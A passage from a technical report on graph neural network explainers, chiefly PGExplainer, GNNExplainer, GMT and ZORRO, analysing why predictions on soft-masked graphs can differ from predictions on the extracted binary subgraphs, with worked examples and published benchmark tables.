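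Luo and colleagues report that relatively high temperatures worked well in their experiments, and they worry that low ones would make the explainer hard to train. The concern is reasonable because the gradient of a weight with respect to its logit is e(1 − e) ÷ τ, which nearly vanishes once the weight is close to 0 or 1. For the draw of u = 0.7 above, the gradient is over 20 times smaller at a temperature of 0.1 than at 5 (own derivation). A low temperature therefore makes the samples nearly binary but leaves little gradient for training on most edges.

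### What happens after training

The noise is used only during training. In DIG, the sampling function adds noise and divides by the temperature during training, but afterward it just returns sigmoid(ω). DGL also describes its sampling step as one for training.

The resulting mask contains the edge probabilities themselves, so it is the average of the binary graphs they describe. PGExplainer therefore ends with the kind of weighted graph that GNNExplainer uses during optimisation. The mask is also sharper than most of those used in training. An edge with a logit of 4.4 had a typical weight of 0.9 in training at the final temperature of 2, but has a weight of 0.988 in the resulting mask (own arithmetic).

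The last step is binarisation. To extract a subgraph, Luo and colleagues take the edges with the highest logits. Ranking by probability would give the same edges, since the sigmoid preserves order. A threshold of 0.5 keeps every edge with a positive logit, which yields the most probable subgraph, but not necessarily a typical one. If all 25 edges of a graph had a probability of 0.6, the threshold would keep all 25, although an average draw has only 15 and a draw with all 25 occurs about three times in a million (own example).

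PGExplainer trains on noisy weighted graphs, produces a noiseless weighted graph and presents an unweighted subgraph. Maddison and colleagues evaluate the discrete version of their model at test time. PGExplainer could be evaluated similarly by sampling binary graphs with the learned probabilities and running the GNN on them. This would take little compute, and comparing the resulting loss with the loss on weighted samples would show how much the relaxation distorts the objective.

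DIG computes its built-in scores differently. It selects the top k edges (10 by default), collects the nodes they touch, and scores this set of nodes as SubgraphX does, with all edges left in place. The GNN therefore doesn't run on the extracted edges alone. The value of k can also be misleading. In the earlier release of DIG, the selection function treats the two directions of an edge as separate entries, so k = 10 covers five bonds of a molecule. The plotting function doubles k for undirected graphs, so it would draw ten bonds.

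The basic method also does nothing to keep the selected edges connected. Luo and colleagues propose an optional penalty for neighbouring edges with different weights, but leave it out of their main comparison. They also propose penalising only the amount by which the total edge weight exceeds a fixed budget.

### The case for noise and for a shared explainer

The best reason to add noise is to make finely tuned masks unreliable. GNNExplainer can settle on a weight of 0.43 because the GNN happens to respond well to exactly that value. In PGExplainer, the weights vary independently from sample to sample, so a mask that depends on exact values or on a precise balance between several edges will often fail and raise the average loss.

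The protection this gives depends on the temperature. At a logit of 0, the middle half of the samples lies between 0.45 and 0.55 at a temperature of 5, and between 0.37 and 0.63 at a temperature of 2 (own arithmetic). The GNN's response must therefore hold across a band of fractional weights, which is a weaker requirement than holding at 0 and 1.

The 2024 journal version of the paper, *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* by Luo, Zhao and colleagues, tests the noise directly by restricting the random number u to the range from s to 1 − s. The noise is complete at s = 0 and absent at s = 0.5. On MUTAG, noise improved the explanations consistently. On Tree-Cycles, the dataset of six-node cycles attached to a tree, they report that noise helped for s between 0.1 and 0.3. Even at s = 0.1, an edge with a learned probability of 0.5 gets a weight between 0.25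 and 0.75 at a temperature of 2 (own arithmetic). The experiment is thus evidence that noise helps, but doesn't show that nearly binary weights do.

Guerra, Spinelli and colleagues (2022) doubted that noise was enough. In *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, they made the mask binary during training because they were concerned that soft masks introduce new evidence.

PGExplainer's other main advantage is its shared network, which explains graphs quickly once trained. In the journal version's timings, GNNExplainer took 935 milliseconds to explain a BA-2motifs graph, while a trained PGExplainer took 80. For a MUTAG molecule, the times were 410 and 10 milliseconds. The advertised speed-up of up to 108 times excludes training. With training included, PGExplainer's times rise to 9.9 seconds on BA-2motifs and 42.6 seconds on MUTAG. If training is needed only once per dataset,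 PGExplainer becomes faster overall after about 12 graphs on BA-2motifs and 107 molecules on MUTAG (own arithmetic).

Sharing one network across graphs may also improve the explanations, because PGExplainer must learn a rule that works for many graphs, whereas GNNExplainer can fit its weights to the peculiarities of one. Luo and colleagues found that edge AUC on new instances rose and varied less with more training instances, although a handful already gave fairly good results.

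### The original results

The 2020 experiments measured edge AUC but did not test the GNN's response to the extracted subgraph. PGExplainer had a higher AUC than GNNExplainer on all six datasets. The headline gain of 24.7% is the relative increase in AUC on BA-2motifs, from 0.742 to 0.926. These experiments used a GNN design from the GNNExplainer paper, and the 2024 version repeats the comparison with a standard GCN.

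| Dataset | GNNExplainer, original GNN | PGExplainer, original GNN | GNNExplainer, GCN | PGExplainer, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.825 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.498 | 0.566 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.843 |

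PGExplainer still does best on five of the six datasets, but on BA-2motifs its AUC is now not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. Luo and colleagues attribute the general decline to the GCN's weaker performance. That can't fully explain the result on BA-2motifs, where the GCN still classifies 95% of the test graphs correctly. The GCN may be using something other than the planted motif.

Guerra and colleagues had already run the original code with its original settings on a GIN and obtained different AUCs, 0.99 on BA-2motifs and 0.63 (standard deviation 0.18) on the larger molecule set. The AUC on BA-2motifs therefore ranges from 0.57 to 0.99 depending on the GNN, a larger difference than the one between the two explainers in the original comparison.

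Luo and colleagues also varied the size and entropy penalties. PGExplainer did well without either penalty on every synthetic dataset except BA-Community, where the entropy penalty was important. These are again AUC results, so they give little indication of whether the masks would be close to binary without the penalties.

The journal version adds a test that runs the GNN on altered graphs. Luo and colleagues delete edges in order of weight and record how fast the GNN's accuracy falls. On BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid, accuracy falls faster with PGExplainer's ranking than with GNNExplainer's. The test is similar to Fidelity+ and doesn't show how the GNN responds to the explanation alone.

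The same article describes a version in which the GNN is trained further, together with the explainer, on full graphs and on sampled weighted graphs, so the GNN is also trained on fractional edge weights. On Tree-Grid, edge AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82 while accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.92, and on Tree-Cycles both improved slightly. But the explanations then describe the retrained GNN, not the user's original one.

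## Why the extracted subgraph can get a different prediction

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both produce a soft mask, from which the user extracts a subgraph. The network's prediction on that subgraph can differ from its prediction on the soft-masked graph for several reasons. Many intermediate weights can add up to the effect of a few whole edges. A nonlinear network's output on an average graph differs from its average output over the individual graphs. The cut-off for keeping edges can be too high or too low. Software often gives unwanted edges a weight of zero during the search but deletes them afterwards, and some networks produce different outputs in the two cases. In practice these causes occur together, but small examples can isolate them.

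### A class that needs two edges

Suppose a node has four edges, each carrying a message of 1. The network multiplies each message by its edge weight, adds up the results, and predicts the positive class if the sum is at least 1.5. On an unweighted graph, each edge adds 1, so a positive prediction needs at least two edges. The table, calculated for this report, shows the results for five masks. Its last column gives the share of positive predictions when each edge is kept at random with a probability equal to its weight.

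| Weights | Sum | Weighted graph | Keep weights above 0.5 | Keep top 2 | Positive random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.8 | positive | no edges, negative | positive | 61% |
| 0.375, 0.375, 0.375, 0.375 | 1.5 | positive | no edges, negative | positive | 48% |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.4 | negative | no edges, negative | positive | 44% |
| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 | positive | one edge, negative | positive | 50% |
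| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | positive | two edges, positive | positive | 100% |

In the first row, the mask preserves the prediction, but a threshold of 0.5 leaves no edges and a threshold of 0.4 leaves all four. Two edges would be enough to preserve the prediction, but no threshold can select just two because the weights are equal. In the third row, by contrast, the weighted graph does not preserve the prediction, although any two of its edges would.

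The size penalty is lower with fractional weights here, because a soft mask can give a positive prediction with a total weight of only 1.5, while the smallest unweighted subgraph that does so has a total weight of 2. Whether the search favors the soft mask depends on how much the entropy penalty offsets this difference. The next table adds up the two penalties for three masks that all give a positive prediction, first with PyTorch Geometric's default coefficients for GNNExplainer and then with the coefficients in DIG's code for PGExplainer (own arithmetic, counting each edge once).

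| Weights | Penalty, PyTorch Geometric | Penalty, DIG |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.181 | 0.015 |
| 0.375, 0.375, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.669 | 0.015 |

With the first set of coefficients, two whole edges have by far the lowest penalty, and the main risk is that the search stops before it reaches them. With the second set, both fractional masks have lower penalties than the binary one, so a longer search would not help. PGExplainer's noise makes it hard to hold a sum at exactly 1.5, but the penalties do not push the sum away from that value.

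Pushing the weights towards 0 and 1 reduces the problem but does not remove it. The masks (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, 0.375) have the same total weight, but their entropies, summed over the edges, are 0.69 and 2.65 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms), so the first is much closer to binary by this measure. Only its second edge is undecided, but the prediction depends on that edge. Keeping only edges with weights above 0.5 drops it and still gives the wrong class.

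### Where the cut falls

For the mask (1, 0.5, 0, 0), the thresholds "above 0.5" and "at least 0.5" give opposite predictions. Papers rarely specify which they use, and software is not always consistent. In DIG's PGExplainer code, the function that selects edges for scoring keeps those with weights strictly above that of the (k+1)-th edge, while the function that selects edges for plotting keeps those with weights at least as high as that of the k-th. If four edges all weigh 0.45 and k is 2, the scoring function selects none of them and the plotting function draws all four (own reading of the code). Exact ties are plausible, since PGExplainer gives equal weights to the matching edges of a symmetrical molecule.

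Top-k gives a positive prediction in every row of the first table only because k happens to match the number of edges the class needs, so the table doesn't show that top-k is more reliable. With k = 1, every row would be negative. A user who doesn't know this number can run the network on the subgraph for several values of k and look for the value at which the original prediction returns. This takes one run per value, far less computation than the search itself.

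### Zero weight and deletion

Even when a mask contains only zeros and ones, the network can make different predictions on the masked graph and the extracted subgraph. Take a node whose three neighbours have the features 3, 0 and 0, and a network that averages over neighbours. The mask (1, 0, 0) keeps only the first edge. If the neighbours on the two masked edges still count in the average, it is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. Deleting those edges makes it 3 ÷ 1 = 3. The full graph also gives 1, so the mask appears to change nothing during the search, even though deleting the edges triples the average.

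Another option is to divide by the sum of the weights. The network does this when the weights are put in the adjacency matrix and it computes its averages from that matrix. The table compares the options for the same three neighbours, using values I calculated for this report.

| Weights | Divide by number of neighbours | Divide by sum of weights | Delete edges below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
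| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

When the mask is binary, dividing by the sum of the weights gives the same result as deleting the edges with weight zero. But multiplying all the weights by 0.1 leaves the average unchanged, so the size penalty can shrink the whole mask without affecting the prediction. Dividing by the number of neighbours has the opposite drawback, because reducing all the weights together shrinks the result even though their proportions stay the same.

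In DIG's code, masked edges still count towards a node's number of neighbours, at least in networks that compute this number from the edge list. The code attaches the mask weights to the network's PyTorch Geometric message-passing layers and runs the network on the node features and the complete edge list, including edges with a weight of zero. The network receives no edge weights as input, so a GCN that computes its scaling from the list will use each node's number of edges in the full graph (own reading of the code).

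The difference can be large for a GCN, which typically divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' edge counts. If the nodes have nine and four edges, it divides the message by 6. If the explanation keeps only the edge between them and the user deletes the rest, both counts fall to one and the GCN divides the message by 1, making it six times as large as it was under the mask (own example, ignoring the extra edge from each node to itself that GCNs usually add).

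Networks that sum over neighbours, such as GIN, don't have this problem, because adding a message of zero doesn't change the sum. Networks that take the maximum have it when the remaining messages are all negative. If two neighbours send −2 and −1 and the mask sets the second message to zero, the maximum is 0, whereas deleting the second edge gives −2.

In an undated thread on DGL's discussion forum, *Question about GNNExplainer*, a user asked about the denominator. A respondent agreed that edges with zero weight still count in the denominator of a mean, but said the zeros make no difference. This is true for a sum but not for a mean. The user then pointed out that continuous weights also make the aggregated features smaller than normal. The respondent answered that GNNExplainer is meant to work this way, because if smaller features leave the prediction unchanged, the edges were less important.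 This argument works when one edge's weight shrinks and the others keep theirs, but it fails when all the weights shrink together. In the third row of the first table, for example, the prediction is lost with four edges at weight 0.35, but would have been kept with two edges at full weight.

Deleting edges can also leave isolated nodes, and whoever extracts the subgraph has to decide whether to keep them. Suppose the explanation of a 25-node BA-2motifs graph is a five-node house, and that after message passing each house node has the value 3 and each isolated node the value 1. If all nodes stay, a mean readout gives 1.4 and a sum readout gives 35. If the isolated nodes are removed, the results are 3 and 15 (own example). Even a GIN with a sum readout can therefore give two predictions for what a reader would consider the same explanation.

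Some methods avoid deleting edges. GraphMask, an explainer that learns a separate edge mask for each layer, replaces the message on a dropped edge with a learned vector. Yuan and colleagues explain that this avoids changing the structure of the graph. Neighbour counts stay the same, but the explanation depends on what the learned vector contributes, which a drawing of the subgraph doesn't show.

### Introduced evidence

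Yuan and colleagues call the general problem with soft masks "introduced evidence". They write that any weight other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the input graph and so affect the explanation. The idea comes from research on explaining image classifiers, where methods learn a soft mask over the pixels to find the important regions. Yuan and colleagues consider the problem harder on graphs because an adjacency matrix contains only discrete values, and a soft mask destroys that property.

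Any subgraph of the four-edge node's graph must give the node a sum of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The soft mask instead produces a sum of 1.8, and the positive prediction is a response to that value. Whether a real network makes sensible predictions from such inputs depends on what it learned in training.

A graph explainer can remove an edge completely, whereas an image explainer must still give a masked pixel some colour, and black or grey may mean something to the classifier (own comparison). Soft masks lose this advantage because they weight edges instead of removing them.

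Yuan and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer cannot avoid introduced evidence, because its masks remain soft despite the entropy penalty. They argue that binary masks avoid it because they introduce no new numerical value. The network can still compute new values from a binary mask, however. In the averaging example, deletion raised the node's value from 1 to 3 using only zeros and ones. ZORRO, one of the methods they credit with avoiding the problem, selects nodes and features with a binary mask but replaces everything it leaves out with random noise when it scores a selection. This noise is also new content, though averaging the score over enough draws removes at least some of its effect.

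Yuan and colleagues write that PGExplainer's sampled masks are not strictly discrete but can "largely alleviate" the problem. Guerra and colleagues made the masks binary, which suggests that they disagreed, and the high temperatures in the published settings support their view.

DIG's implementation makes the samples less binary than the formula suggests. It stores an undirected edge as two entries, one for each direction, draws separate noise for each and averages the two results. At a temperature of 1 and a logit of 0, 80% of single draws lie between 0.1 and 0.9, but 96% of these averages do. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this. As the temperature approaches zero, each direction's value becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the two values differ in half of all draws and the edge gets a weight of 0.5 (own derivation from the code, assuming a logit of 0 in both directions). Getting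 binary samples would require drawing the noise once per undirected edge.

This general objection doesn't establish how large the effect is. A fractional weight can be harmless, for instance in a network whose output changes in proportion to the weight. We can make the objection more precise by specifying what the network's output on the weighted graph is supposed to approximate.

### The average output as a multilinear extension

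If the weights are probabilities of keeping edges, a natural target is the network's average output over subgraphs sampled with those probabilities. *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) studies this target for networks with built-in explanations. In these networks, an extractor gives every edge a weight, and a classifier makes the prediction from the weighted graph. The two parts are trained together, whereas GNNExplainer and PGExplainer explain an existing network.

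With f(S) for the classifier's output on a subgraph S and w(e) for the weight of an edge e, the average output is

F(w) = Σ f(S) · Π w(e) · Π (1 − w(e))

The sum covers all subgraphs S. The first product covers the edges in S and the second covers the edges left out, so multiplying them gives the probability of drawing S. F is the multilinear extension of f, which means it equals f on every binary mask and is also defined on fractional masks. "Multilinear" means that F changes linearly as any one weight goes from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed.

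For the four-edge node with equal weights w, with an output of 1 for the positive class and 0 otherwise, the formula becomes

F = 1 − (1 − w)⁴ − 4w(1 − w)³

At w = 0.45 this is 0.61, the share of positive draws in the first table. On the weighted graph, which is the average of the draws, the network outputs 1, so it predicts the positive class with certainty even though that class wins in only 61% of draws.

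Computing F exactly requires running the classifier on each of the 2^m subgraphs. The usual networks with built-in explanations instead run it once on the weighted graph, which implicitly assumes that the output at the average graph equals the average output. Chen and colleagues point out that this requires a linear classifier. They also claim that a network with more than one round of message passing fails this condition even without nonlinear activation functions, because it multiplies by the weights once per round.

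Their proof of this claim mistakenly raises each entry of the adjacency matrix to the power k, where k is the number of rounds, whereas message passing raises the matrix itself to that power. This affects when the claim holds (own derivation). An entry of the matrix power sums, over all walks of k steps between two nodes, the product of the weights along each walk. If the edges in a walk are all different, their draws are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and the weighted graph gives the correct result. An error arises only for walks that use the same edge more than once. Using an edge twice in a binary graph has the same effect as using it once, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0, but in the weighted graph an edge of weight 0.5 used twice counts as 0.25 instead of 0.5.

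In an undirected graph, messages can always go along an edge and come straight back, so walks that use an edge twice are common and the claim generally holds. In a directed graph without cycles, no walk uses an edge twice, so a linear network of any depth would give the exact average.

The earlier example of a triangle with a tail, whose soft mask weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, shows how the error grows with depth (own arithmetic). The network still sums neighbours' numbers, but now over up to three rounds.

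| Rounds | Full graph | Weighted graph | Average over random subgraphs | Extracted triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 22 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 12 |
| 3 | 48 | 13.5 | 18.7 | 24 |

After one round, the weighted graph gives exactly the average and comes close to the triangle. After three rounds, it gives 28% of the full graph's output, while the triangle gives 50%. The difference grows even though the mask and the subgraph are the same in every row. Part of the growing difference comes from repeated edges, and the rest comes from the triangle being better connected than a typical draw.

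In this example, the output on the weighted graph is too low. Chen and colleagues note that a linear network with two rounds and a single output is convex, so Jensen's inequality holds in the same direction as in GNNExplainer's relaxation. Real networks also have nonlinear activations, which can make the output too low or too high, and in the four-edge example it was too high. Chen and colleagues report that the error can be larger in more complicated networks than in linear ones.

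### Two remedies and their results

Chen and colleagues propose two versions of a network called GMT. One version, GMT-lin, applies the weights in only one round of message passing. No walk then includes the same weight twice, so for a linear network the output on the weighted graph equals the average output.

The drawback is that edges outside the explanation still carry messages in the unweighted rounds. With two rounds on the triangle graph, a binary mask that keeps only the triangle gives 14 under this scheme, whereas deleting the tail gives 12 (own arithmetic). GMT-lin therefore correctly averages a quantity that differs from the output on the extracted subgraph.

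GMT-sam estimates the average output directly. During training, it draws several binary subgraphs, runs the classifier on each and averages the predictions. To compute gradients through the draws, it uses the straight-through estimator, which treats the binary step as if it were smooth.

The paper's theorem guarantees that with t draws, the estimate is within ε of the true average with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−tε²/4). For 100 draws and an error of 0.1, this guaranteed probability is only 22%. But the standard error of an average of 100 probabilities is at most 0.05, so an error of more than 0.1 would be uncommon (own arithmetic).

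Chen and colleagues found that the quality of the explanations levels off as the number of draws increases, and that many draws can disturb training early on, when all weights are near their starting values. Every subgraph is then about equally likely and contributes its own gradient, including those that contain misleading patterns.

The experiments mainly compare against GSAT, an earlier network with built-in explanations that runs its classifier on a weighted graph. The table gives edge AUCs for GIN-based networks on six datasets. MNIST-75sp consists of graphs made from images of handwritten digits. In the Spurious-Motif datasets, a misleading pattern correlates with the label in the training data, and the number indicates how strongly. Most of the figures for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer come from earlier papers.

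| Method | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif 0.5 | Spurious-Motif 0.7 | Spurious-Motif 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.623 | 0.589 |
| PGExplainer | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.693 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| GSAT | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.805 | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.653 |
| GMT-lin | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.830 | 0.761 | 0.765 | 0.806 |
| GMT-sam | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.735 |

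On BA-2motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's AUC is already close to 1. On the other four datasets, GMT-sam's AUC is 0.06 to 0.12 higher than GSAT's. With a different architecture, PNA, GMT-sam improves on GSAT on every dataset, including BA-2motifs, where the AUC rises from 0.894 to 0.996.

The comparison between GSAT and GMT-sam is informative about the effect of the relaxation because both methods learn edge probabilities and differ mainly in whether the classifier trains on weighted graphs or sampled binary ones. Comparisons with the post-hoc explainers are much less informative. GSAT also uses a weighted graph, yet it beats them by a wide margin on the first three datasets, so most of that advantage must come from training the explanation and the classifier together. And where the misleading pattern is strongest, the post-hoc PGExplainer does better than GSAT and almost as well as GMT-sam.

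On the Spurious-Motif data, GMT-sam and GSAT spread their mask weight about equally widely over the edges, with a mask entropy of about 4.7 for both. But GMT-sam ranked the motif edges higher, with an average precision of 0.53 at the mildest setting, compared with 0.28 for GSAT. The spread may be similar partly because both methods use a penalty that pulls every edge's probability towards a preset value instead of towards 0 or 1.

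After training the extractor, Chen and colleagues freeze it and train a new classifier that runs on the weighted graph, so that users don't need to draw many subgraphs for each prediction. With a GIN at the mildest Spurious-Motif setting, this step raised GMT-sam's classification accuracy from 46.9% to 60.1%. The same retraining changed GSAT's accuracy from 47.5% to 46.5%. Sampling alone therefore did little for accuracy in this setting, but it produced an extractor whose weights helped a new classifier learn more.

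GMT-sam uses binary subgraphs to learn the explanation but makes its final predictions on a weighted graph. Its final classifier was trained on weighted graphs, unlike the frozen network that GNNExplainer or PGExplainer explains, but the edge AUCs don't measure whether it would make the same prediction on the extracted subgraph.

Chen and colleagues also measure how much the prediction depends on which edges have high weights. They replace the learned weights with random ones whose logits have the same mean and spread, and record how far the class probabilities move. On BA-2motifs and MUTAG, the shift for GSAT was two to three times smaller than for GMT-sam with 10 or 100 draws, so GSAT's predictions depend less on its explanations. This weakness is relevant but distinct from the soft-to-binary gap, because a prediction's sensitivity to random weights doesn't determine whether a sensible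 threshold will change it.

Built-in explanations can also be inconsistent. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) show that networks trained with different random seeds give different explanations. They attribute this to redundant edges, which survive because the pressure for concise explanations is too weak, and they find the redundancy difficult to eliminate. The four-edge node suggests that sampling binary subgraphs wouldn't solve the problem. Any two of its edges are enough for the class, so two training runs can both find a perfect binary explanation and still have no edge in common.

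### Using the average output with a frozen network

GMT's AUCs and accuracies come from networks trained together with their explanations, so they can't be used to predict how much a post-hoc explainer would gain from sampling. A post-hoc explainer also can't retrain the classifier, because that would replace the network the user wants to explain. But the mathematics requires only a function that gives an output for every subgraph, and a frozen GNN is such a function.

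The average output makes it possible to split the soft-to-binary gap into two parts (own derivation). With F for the average probability of the predicted class over subgraphs drawn from the mask,

p(soft) − p(sub) = [p(soft) − F] + [F − p(sub)]

The first bracket is the error from running the network on the average graph. The second is the average prediction over random draws minus the prediction on the subgraph that the user extracts. For four weights of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.5, the brackets are 0.39 and 0.61 if a positive prediction counts as a probability of 1. If the user instead keeps the top two edges, the first bracket is still 0.39 but the second is −0.39, so the two errors cancel. The first bracket depends only on the mask and the network, while the second also depends on the binarisation rule.

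The sampling test suggested for PGExplainer also works for a finished GNNExplainer mask. Sampling a hundred binary subgraphs and running the network once on each gives an estimate of F. The test needs no training, so it avoids the difficulties that Chen and colleagues had with many draws. The draws must remove edges the same way the final extraction does. Otherwise the second bracket also includes the difference between giving an edge zero weight and deleting it.

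Multilinearity also offers a better way to binarise a mask than a threshold. Because F is linear in each weight, a weight can always be moved to either 0 or 1 without lowering F. Repeating this edge by edge gives a binary mask whose output is at least as high as the average at the start (own derivation, a standard argument for multilinear functions). In the four-edge example, F starts at 0.61. Setting the first weight to 1 raises F to 0.83, while setting it to 0 lowers F to 0.43, so the weight is set to 1. Setting the second weight to 1 then raises F to 1. The other two edges no longer affect the output and can be removed. The remaining two edges give a positive prediction, whereas a threshold of 0.5 returned no edges.

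For 25 edges, with a hundred draws for each of the two options per edge, this takes 5,000 runs of the network, compared with 100 to 300 for GNNExplainer's search. The estimates are noisy, so the procedure can choose wrongly when the two options are close. Without a size penalty, nothing in the procedure favors dropping an edge that helps only slightly. Such a penalty is easy to add because the expected number of edges is also linear in each weight.

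For the same reason, the average loss over binary subgraphs still has a binary optimum with a size penalty. This result depends on taking logarithms before averaging. Chen and colleagues average the probabilities first, and with a size penalty, their objective can have its optimum at a fractional weight (own derivation).

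## The case for keeping the mask binary during the search

Critics of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer argue that a method that returns a binary subgraph should run the network on binary subgraphs from the start, instead of binarising the mask at the end. The search then uses p(sub) directly and never uses p(soft).

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020), which introduced GraphMask, argues that removing an edge completely without changing the prediction shows that the network did not need that edge. A low weight doesn't show this, because any value other than zero can still pass information on. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) argues that soft masks are hard for readers to interpret. It also requires an explanation to be valid, which means that the network must make the same prediction from the explanation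 alone. The SubgraphX paper (Yuan and colleagues) adds that the importance of single edges doesn't convert directly into the importance of a subgraph. In the four-edge example, all four edges are equally important, but their scores don't show that the prediction needs two of them.

*MPGE* (2026), which explains predictions about molecules, takes a milder position. It still learns a soft ranking of the edges, but it treats the final binary subgraph as the explanation and evaluates that. It scans subgraphs along the ranking, starting with the top edge and adding one edge at a time. This exposes any soft-to-binary gap before the user sees the result, and it takes little compute, because a molecule with 31 bonds has only 31 such subgraphs (own arithmetic). The scan can't find a good subgraph unless it consists of the top-ranked edges, and the paper gives no guarantee that its result is the smallest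 possible.

ZORRO, SubgraphX and GraphMask replace the excluded parts with noise, zero features and a learned vector, respectively, so none of them runs the network on the bare subgraph that a reader would see in a drawing.

### ZORRO: adding one node or feature at a time

ZORRO explains the label of a node by selecting other nodes and features, not edges. In a citation network, for example, it might select five documents and fifteen words. It keeps the selected features of the selected nodes and replaces every other number in the feature table with a random one, drawn from the values that the same feature takes elsewhere in the dataset. The edges stay in place. The score of a selection S is

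RDT-fidelity(S) = share of random fillings for which the network still predicts the original class

The name comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a message before the receiver loses too much of it. Unlike Fidelity−, RDT-fidelity is better when it is higher. Funke and colleagues estimate it from 100 fillings, and the search runs as follows:

1. Score each node alone with all features visible, and each feature alone with all nodes visible. Select the best one.
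2. Take the ten highest-ranked remaining nodes and the ten highest-ranked remaining features from step 1, and score the selection with each of them added in turn.
3. Make the one addition that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score exceeds a threshold τ, for which the experiments use 0.85 and 0.98.

The first step takes a shortcut by scoring nodes and features separately. A node alone or a feature alone selects nothing, so without the shortcut the search would have to score every node-feature pair. On the citation network Cora, a typical node has 19 nodes within reach of the GNN's two layers, and each has 1,433 features. That makes 27,227 pairs to score, whereas the first step needs only 1,452 scores (own arithmetic).

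Funke and colleagues use noise instead of zeros because zeros are not neutral. When they set all features to zero in three citation networks, the GNNs still made the original prediction for 8% to 50% of the nodes, depending on the dataset and architecture. A test that sets the features outside an explanation to zero would therefore count an empty explanation as valid for those nodes.

Noise also helps the greedy search, as an example constructed for this report shows. Suppose the network predicts the positive class if the neighbours' numbers add up to at least 1.5, all four neighbours have the number 1, and 0 and 1 are equally common in the dataset. With zeros as the filling, adding any one neighbour to an empty selection leaves the prediction negative, so the search has no basis for choosing. With random fillings, the score rises from 0.69 for the empty selection to 0.875 for one neighbour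 and 1 for two. But if τ is 0.85, the search stops at one neighbour, and setting the other three to zero turns the prediction negative. The higher threshold of 0.98 avoids this by making the search add a second neighbour.

Even with noise, Funke and colleagues found cases in which no single addition raised the score. They rely on the ranking from step 1 to continue in these cases. When they scored all remaining candidates instead of the top ten, the results were no better and sometimes worse. The search also never removes anything, so an early choice stays in the explanation even if later ones make it unnecessary (own observation).

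### How ZORRO compared with the soft-mask explainers

The main experiment covers 300 nodes from each of three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed). It uses four architectures: GCN, GIN, the graph attention network (GAT), and APPNP, which spreads its predictions over the graph in a way similar to Google's PageRank. Because ZORRO selects nodes, Funke and colleagues had to convert the other explainers' edge masks into node masks, which they did by giving half of each edge's weight to each of its two end nodes.

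The paper measures a mask's size by the entropy of its weights, after scaling them to sum to 1. Raising e to this entropy, a conversion added in this report, gives an effective number of selected items, which is easier to read. The table shows the results for the GCN on Cora. Validity is the share of nodes whose prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation is set to zero.

| Method | Effective features | Effective nodes | RDT-fidelity | Validity |
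|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, soft mask | 1,433 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| GNNExplainer, top 50% | 716 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GNNExplainer, top 30% | 430 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| PGExplainer | all | 6 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| ZORRO, τ = 0.85 | 7 | 4 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| ZORRO, τ = 0.98 | 15 | 5 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

ZORRO preserves the prediction with far fewer features than the other methods. It has an advantage in the RDT-fidelity column because it is the only method that optimises that score, but it also has the highest validity, which it doesn't optimise directly. GNNExplainer's feature mask is close to useless here because its weights are practically uniform, with entropy equal to the maximum possible for 1,433 features.

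The comparison is less clear for edges, the subject of the soft-mask dispute. No method in this experiment removes edges, and PGExplainer doesn't produce a feature mask. The treatment of PGExplainer is also hard to follow, because the main text describes its masks as soft, while the appendix lists them as already hard and repeats the same scores.

Funke and colleagues converted the other soft masks to binary in three ways: keeping the top 50% of entries, keeping the top 30%, or scaling the mask to run from 0 to 1 and keeping every entry above 0.01. The third rule raises GNNExplainer's validity on Cora to 0.98, but only because it keeps nearly every entry.

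Averaging their figures over the twelve combinations of dataset and architecture gives GNNExplainer a validity of 0.82 with the raw mask, 0.83 with the top 50% and 0.76 with the top 30% (own averages). For plain gradients, binarising raised validity from 0.29 with the raw mask to 0.83 with the top 30%, probably because raw gradient values are small, so multiplying the features by them leaves the network with almost no input. Based on the raw masks, the main text compares gradients to an empty explanation, but with binary masks of equal size, gradients had higher validity than GNNExplainer.

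That result supports running the network on binary inputs, at least for evaluation, but it doesn't show that the search must be binary too.

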